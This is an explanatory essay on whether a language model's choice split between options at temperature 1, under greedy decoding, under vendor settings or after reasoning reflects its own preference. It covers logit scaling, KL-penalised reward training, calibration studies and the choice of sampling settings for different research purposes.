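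This is a good reason to call temperature 1 native in the training sense, at least for a pretrained model, but a weaker reason to treat the split as a preference. Training minimises the average loss over a large body of text, so the probabilities can be far off for an unusual prompt, such as a choice between two portfolios labelled A and B. The probabilities also estimate what writers wrote. Sun and Zhang suggest that a model's probabilities for diaper brands may derive from market shares in its training data, in which case a 70/30 split between Pampers and Huggies would describe what shoppers buy.

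### Doubling the logits

A temperature of 1 has no special status on its own. The last layer of a language model multiplies a list of internal values by a matrix of weights to produce the logits. Suppose someone doubles every weight in that matrix and publishes the result as a new model. Each logit is twice as large, so sampling the new model at temperature 2 gives the same probabilities as sampling the original at temperature 1, for every prompt.

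No test of the outputs could tell these two systems apart. Yet in the portfolio example, the split at temperature 1 is 70/30 for the original and 84.5/15.5 for the copy. Each split is native to its own file in the computational sense, so what counts as unmodified depends partly on how the file stores the weights.

A defender of temperature 1 can reply that training fixed the weights and the temperature together, because it computed the loss from the original weights at temperature 1. The copy reaches the same loss at temperature 2 and a higher loss at temperature 1. Defining the model's own distribution by training therefore gives the same distribution for the original and the copy.

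This reply suggests a test for pretrained models. A researcher could run the model on ordinary text at several temperatures and find the one with the lowest log loss. That temperature would be about 1 for the original and 2 for the copy, so the researcher wouldn't need to know which file came first. The test does not carry over to assistants, because post-training optimizes them for goals other than predicting ordinary text.

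### How post-training sets the sharpness

Much post-training aims to increase a *reward*, a numerical score for how good a reply is. To keep the model from changing too much, developers often subtract a penalty based on the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For one-token answers, let p₀(i) be the starting model's probability of token i, p(i) the new probability and r(i) the reward. Training then tries to maximise

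sum of p(i) × r(i) − c × sum of p(i) × ln( p(i) / p₀(i) )

where the developer chooses c, the weight of the penalty. The best possible p follows in four steps:

1. Define p\*(i) = p₀(i) × exp(r(i)/c) / Z, where Z is the sum of p₀(j) × exp(r(j)/c) over all tokens.
2. Take logarithms and rearrange, which gives r(i) = c × ln( p\*(i) / p₀(i) ) + c × ln(Z).
3. Substitute this into the quantity to be maximised. The terms in p₀ cancel and leave c × ln(Z) − c × sum of p(i) × ln( p(i) / p\*(i) ).
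4. The first term does not depend on p. The remaining sum is the KL divergence of p from p\*, which is never negative and is zero only when p = p\*. The maximum is therefore at p\*.

For two options, the result is

new log-odds of A over B = old log-odds + (r(A) − r(B)) / c

A reward gap of 1 thus adds 2 to the log-odds when c is 0.5 and 10 when c is 0.1.

| Penalty weight c | Added log-odds | Share of A, starting from 50/50 | Share of A, starting from 70/30 |
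|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73.1% | 86.4% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 88.1% | 94.5% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 99.995% | 99.998% |

Developers often fit the reward to human comparisons with a Bradley–Terry model, in which a reward 1 higher for A than for B means that about 73% of raters prefer A. A model that initially chose A and B equally often and was trained to the optimum with c = 0.1 would choose B about once in 22,000 answers, although about 27% of raters prefer B.

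The penalty weight c acts like a temperature during training, but a sampling temperature can't undo its effect. Suppose the reward is higher by 1 for the first option in two different pairs, and the starting model chose that option 70% of the time in one pair and 30% in the other. After training, the log-odds are 2.85 and 1.15 with c = 0.5, and 10.85 and 9.15 with c = 0.1. Reducing the larger values to the smaller ones would take a temperature of 3.8 for the first pair and 7.9 for the second. Two companies could therefore start from the same pretrained model and use the same reward, but with different penalty weights, and release assistants whose choice splits can't be matched with a single temperature.

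Temperature 1 can still be an assistant's native setting in the training sense, because the developer normally computes p(i) without dividing the logits by a temperature. But the size of the log-odds then depends on c as well as the reward. The unit of reward is also arbitrary, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving c.

The formula describes an optimum that real training may not reach, and post-training usually combines several methods. *Supervised fine-tuning*, for example, trains the model to imitate sample answers and again minimises log loss. If the data contain only one answer to each prompt, they do not show how often another answer would have been acceptable.

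Measurements show that reward training concentrates the probabilities. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) tracked the entropy of a reply's first token as a supervised fine-tuned model was trained against a reward model. The entropy fell steadily. For one prompt, which asked for a short description of two children playing with a ball on a beach, the first-token probabilities were also more concentrated after reward training than before. These results agree with the direction of the effect the formula predicts but don't test its size.

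### Calibration before and after post-training

Factual questions allow a check of the model's probabilities against known answers. A model is *calibrated* if, for example, the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are right 70% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) is the usual historical reference for the finding that post-training makes calibration worse.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that pretrained models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that instruction tuning and training on human feedback harm calibration even when accuracy rises. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) gives a similar account of next-token probabilities, citing studies from 2022 to 2025. So before post-training, a probability of 70% at temperature 1 is a fair estimate of how often the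 model is right, but after post-training it often isn't.

*Temperature scaling* corrects a model's probabilities by choosing the temperature at which they best fit the known answers to a set of questions. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes the method as widely used. Suppose an assistant gives 95% probability to its answers on two-option questions, but only 80% of those answers are right. Dividing its log-odds of 2.94 by a temperature of 2.12 gives 1.39, which corresponds to a probability of 80%.

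The assistant's native temperature would be 2.12 for preferences too, and the right temperature for sampling them, only if post-training had sharpened preferences by the same factor as facts. Preference questions have no answer key to check this against. The KL formula gives little reason to expect equal sharpening, because the added log-odds depend on the reward gap for each question.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* also reports that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. Buchanan and Foster put the words "I choose Option" at the start of the model's reply for open-weight models, but at the end of the user's message for proprietary ones. Nobody has shown that this difference affected their scale estimates, but it means the two groups received slightly different prompts even at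 temperature 1.

### Models that can describe a split but not produce it

If sampled answers expressed a probability the model represents, a model that can state a 70/30 split should also be able to answer in that proportion. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested this mainly on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They sampled it 200 times per task at temperature 1 without truncation.

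When the researchers told GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%, it answered "A" all 200 times. When they swapped the percentages, it answered "B" all 200 times. The 70/30 instruction widened the logit gap between the letters from 6.5 to 14.75, making the less likely answer even less likely. Sampling at a temperature of 2, the highest OpenAI's interface allows, would raise the share of "B" to only 0.06%. Producing a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, at which thousands of unrelated tokens would together be far more likely than the two letters.

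Asking GPT-4o to work through a random procedure did not help. When prompted to think of a number between 0 and 1 and choose A if the number was below 0.7, it wrote numbers ranging from 0.23 to 0.65, so it always chose A.

GPT-4o found it much easier to describe the distribution than to sample from it one answer at a time. The researchers measured errors by *total variation distance*, which for two options is the difference between the intended and actual share of one of them. Over five tasks, the average distance was 0.52 when the model gave one answer at a time and 0.03 when it wrote out the probabilities or a list of 20 draws. However, the prompt had already stated the target, so writing it out required little more than copying. The lists were not random either, because ten separately sampled lists had the items in almost the same order.

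A test on survey questions avoided this problem because the prompt did not contain the answer. Jang and colleagues used 100 questions that the Pew Research Center had put to American adults. In one method, GPT-4o answered each question as 100 different people, based on short demographic descriptions. In the other, it estimated the distribution of the public's answers in a single reply. The average distance from the real survey results was 0.46 for the first method and 0.22 for the second. When they repeated some of the questions 50 times with the same demographic description, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time in 57 of 100 cases.

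Jang and colleagues also compared pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions. The table gives the average distance over five tasks and, separately, the distance for the 70/30 task. A model that always answers "A" on that task has a distance of 0.30.

| Model | Average, pretrained | Average, instruction-tuned | 70/30 task, pretrained | 70/30 task, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
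| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

The averages all rose with instruction tuning, but Llama's tuned version came closer to 70/30 than its pretrained version. The tuned Llama 3.1 8B also had the smallest scale parameter in the portfolio study, so in both experiments its logit gaps were small enough for sampling to produce mixed answers.

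The pretrained models saw three worked examples before each question and the tuned ones did not, which could explain part of the gap between them. To rule this out, the researchers kept the prompt fixed and changed only the weights. They subtracted Qwen2.5's pretrained weights from its tuned weights and added varying amounts of the difference to the pretrained model. The average probability of the most likely answer rose from 59% with none of the difference added to 85% with all of it and 95% with 1.25 times as much. The released assistant is the model with the full difference added, and a developer who trained a little less or more would have released a model with a different sharpness.

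This failure is less severe in some newer models. When asked for a 70/30 mix, GPT-5.4 gave its more frequent answer 77% of the time in one run, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a single answer every time. Foster, whose six models included newer ones, says his results on stated probabilities corroborate those of Jang and colleagues.

Given these results, a 70/30 split on a preference question is poor evidence that the model represents its preference as 70% for one option. If a model can state a 70/30 distribution and still give the same answer every time, its next-token probabilities need not match the probabilities it can state.

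The split can still carry information about how the options compare. In the portfolio study, the open-weight models' logit gaps varied with the portfolios' return and risk, which would not happen if the gaps were arbitrary. That study and the one by Jang and colleagues suggest that logit gaps track differences between options on a scale set by training, but are not probabilities that the model could report.

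Varying the prompt made answers more diverse than raising the temperature did. When Jang and colleagues randomly changed the order of the options, the wording and the position of the demographic description, the average entropy of GPT-4o's repeated survey answers rose by 0.417. Raising the temperature to 1.5 added only 0.069. In Qwen3 8B, random prompt variation also brought the combined answers closer to the distribution the model described, reducing the average distance from 0.51 to 0.29. A model's answers across many prompts therefore reflect part of what it can describe about a group of people, even when it gives nearly the same answer every time to any single prompt.

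### Greedy decoding as a settled answer

A rival view is that the sampler's randomness is noise, and that the model's own choice is the token with the highest logit. Greedy decoding has the advantage that doubling every logit does not change which is largest, so a researcher would get the same answer from either of the two files in the thought experiment.

Post-training can still change which option greedy decoding picks. Suppose the starting model chooses A 70% of the time and B 30%, and the reward for B is higher by 1. With a penalty weight of 2, the new log-odds of A over B are 0.35, so greedy decoding picks A. With a penalty weight of 1, they are −0.15, so it picks B.

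The larger problem is that greedy decoding gives a choice but no distribution. Sun and Zhang illustrate this with a price cut for Pampers. If the cut raises the probability of choosing Pampers from 0.49 to 0.51, the greedy choice flips and the model looks very sensitive to price. A much larger rise, from 0.01 to 0.49, leaves the greedy choice unchanged, so the model looks indifferent to price.

The most likely token also may not belong to the most likely reply. Suppose a model starts its reply with token A with a probability of 0.6 and token B with a probability of 0.4. After A, it is equally likely to reach either of two conclusions. After B, it reaches a third conclusion 90% of the time. Greedy decoding starts with A and produces a reply with a probability of 0.30, even though the most likely reply starts with B and has a probability of 0.36. It is therefore reasonable to call the greedy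 reply the model's settled answer when the reply is a single token, but not when it is a chain of reasoning.

Greedy decoding can be a model's native setting in the sense that the model is deployed with it. Mistral recommends a temperature of zero for tasks such as sorting articles into categories. If a company runs a model this way, its customers see only greedy answers, and a split between options measured at temperature 1 would not describe those answers.

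### The settings that vendors choose

In the deployment sense, the native distribution comes from the vendor's settings, which vary between models and even between services offering the same model.

| Model and service | What the researcher can set |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, OpenAI | Temperature up to 2 |
| Claude models that accept sampling settings, Amazon Bedrock | Temperature from 0 to 1 (default 1); top-p (default 0.999); top-k (off by default) |
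| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic | Temperature or top-p, but not both |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5, OpenRouter | Nothing; the service ignores temperature, top-p and top-k |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Amazon Bedrock | The service rejects requests that set a temperature |

The Bedrock defaults come from *Request and Response*, part of AWS's documentation for its service for running other companies' models. On a two-option question, a top-p of 0.999 removes only an answer with a share of 0.1% or less, so it hardly affects close choices. According to Anthropic's 2025 migration guide, Claude Sonnet 4.5 does not accept temperature and top-p together, so a researcher who set both to 1 to rule out hidden defaults would get an error.

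OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models, says in its notes on Claude Opus 4.7 that the model no longer supports temperature, top-p or top-k. Its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says the same of Claude Sonnet 5. According to the user report *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, setting a temperature for Opus 4.7 on Bedrock produces an error.

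Ignoring the temperature setting without returning an error can mislead researchers more than rejecting it. Suppose a researcher sends the same preference question to Opus 4.7 through OpenRouter at temperatures of 0.2, 0.6 and 1. The service ignores the setting, so all three sets of answers come from the same distribution, and the researcher may conclude that the model's preferences are very stable. Before studying the effect of temperature, researchers can check that changing it affects the answers to a prompt known to produce mixed ones.

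Foster notes that the providers in his study do not disclose all of their settings. Without knowing the temperature, nobody can convert measured log-odds into a logit gap.

Researchers have full control over how they sample from open-weight models, but these models often come with a configuration file of recommended settings, like those that Chawla and colleagues used, which common software applies automatically. With a temperature of 0.6 followed by top-p at 0.9, for example, any two-option choice that splits 79/21 or more unevenly at temperature 1 gives the same option every time. Such settings are normal in deployment, but the resulting distribution differs from both the probabilities the model computes and the probabilities that training scored.

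### Answers after reasoning

One could argue that only the choice a model makes after reasoning is its own, because that choice draws on more of what the model can work out and is what the many people who now use reasoning models get. In Foster's experiments, reasoning made most choices nearly deterministic, so counting only choices made after reasoning often replaces a mixed split with a nearly unanimous one.

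Reasoning still doesn't single out one distribution, because the amount of reasoning is itself a setting. OpenRouter's notes on Claude Opus 4.7, for example, mention a new effort level between "high" and "max". Each level could produce a different split, and there is no more reason to treat the split at a vendor's default level as the model's own than the split at its default temperature.

Temperature also affects the reasoning. *Temperature vs thinking level for LLM products* reports that Google advises users of Gemini 3 to leave the temperature at 1.0, because lower values can cause loops in the hidden reasoning or make the model worse at mathematics. If this second-hand account is right, lowering the temperature to get a more consistent answer could lead to worse reasoning and a less considered choice.

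Conversations add a further difficulty because the model's input includes its earlier answers. Foster had each model make ten choices in a row with a record of the previous ones. When told to choose each letter half the time, five of the six models chose the named letter in 49% to 55% of answers, but they switched letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, while independent coin flips would produce about 12 such sequences.

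The overall share was close to correct even though each answer was easy to predict from the one before. Like the composed lists in Jang and colleagues' study, these sequences show that a model can match a proportion when it can see the whole set of answers. A 50% share in one conversation therefore does not mean that each choice had a 50% probability, so preference studies need to start a new conversation for every question.

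### A distribution that belongs to the model and sampler together

One can also deny that the model alone has a choice distribution. The weights turn a prompt into logits, but there is no choice until a rule selects a token. On this view, a choice split belongs to the whole system, including the temperature, truncation, prompt format and reasoning mode. Jang and colleagues make a similar distinction between the probabilities the model supplies and the randomness that decoding adds by drawing from them.

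The thought experiment with doubled logits supports this view, because nobody could tell the original model at temperature 1 from the copy at temperature 2 by their outputs. The view also fits services that hide or fix the sampler, where users can observe only the model and sampler together.

Not all settings describe the model equally well. For a pretrained model, one temperature minimizes log loss on ordinary text, so the choice need not be a matter of convention. Even for an assistant, the weights and the prompt determine the order of two logits and the ratio of one logit gap to another, regardless of the sampler. But an assistant's weights don't determine how large a gap must be to count as a strong preference, because the gap's size also depends on the reward scale, the penalty weight and the amount of training.

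Temperature 1 without truncation is therefore a sound convention for measuring an assistant. It matches the probabilities that training normally adjusts, and other researchers can reproduce it. But the result is the model's own preference strength only if post-training set the size of the logits to reflect how much the model values each option. No evidence on calibration or reward training supports that assumption.

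### Choosing a setting for a purpose

Because the senses of "native" come apart, the right setting depends on what the researcher wants to learn.

| Purpose | Suitable setting | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Compare how strongly one model favours different options | Logits, or temperature 1 without truncation | The unit has no meaning outside that model |
| Predict the answers that users will get | The product's own settings, prompt format and reasoning mode | The result may not hold after the vendor changes a default |
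| Predict the decisions of a system that runs at temperature zero | Greedy decoding, with the options in both orders | It gives no measure of strength |
| Estimate what a group of people would choose | An assistant's description of the distribution, checked against survey data | It describes those people and not the model |
| Compare attitudes between assistants | Trade-off rates, such as the extra return a model needs to accept more risk | The rates can change with the wording |

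For example, a study of whether a company's assistant would sell a customer's shares should use the product as the company runs it, even if that means top-p truncation and an undisclosed temperature. A study of how the same assistant weighs risk against return should use the logits if they are available. The two studies could find very different splits between the same two portfolios and both be correct.
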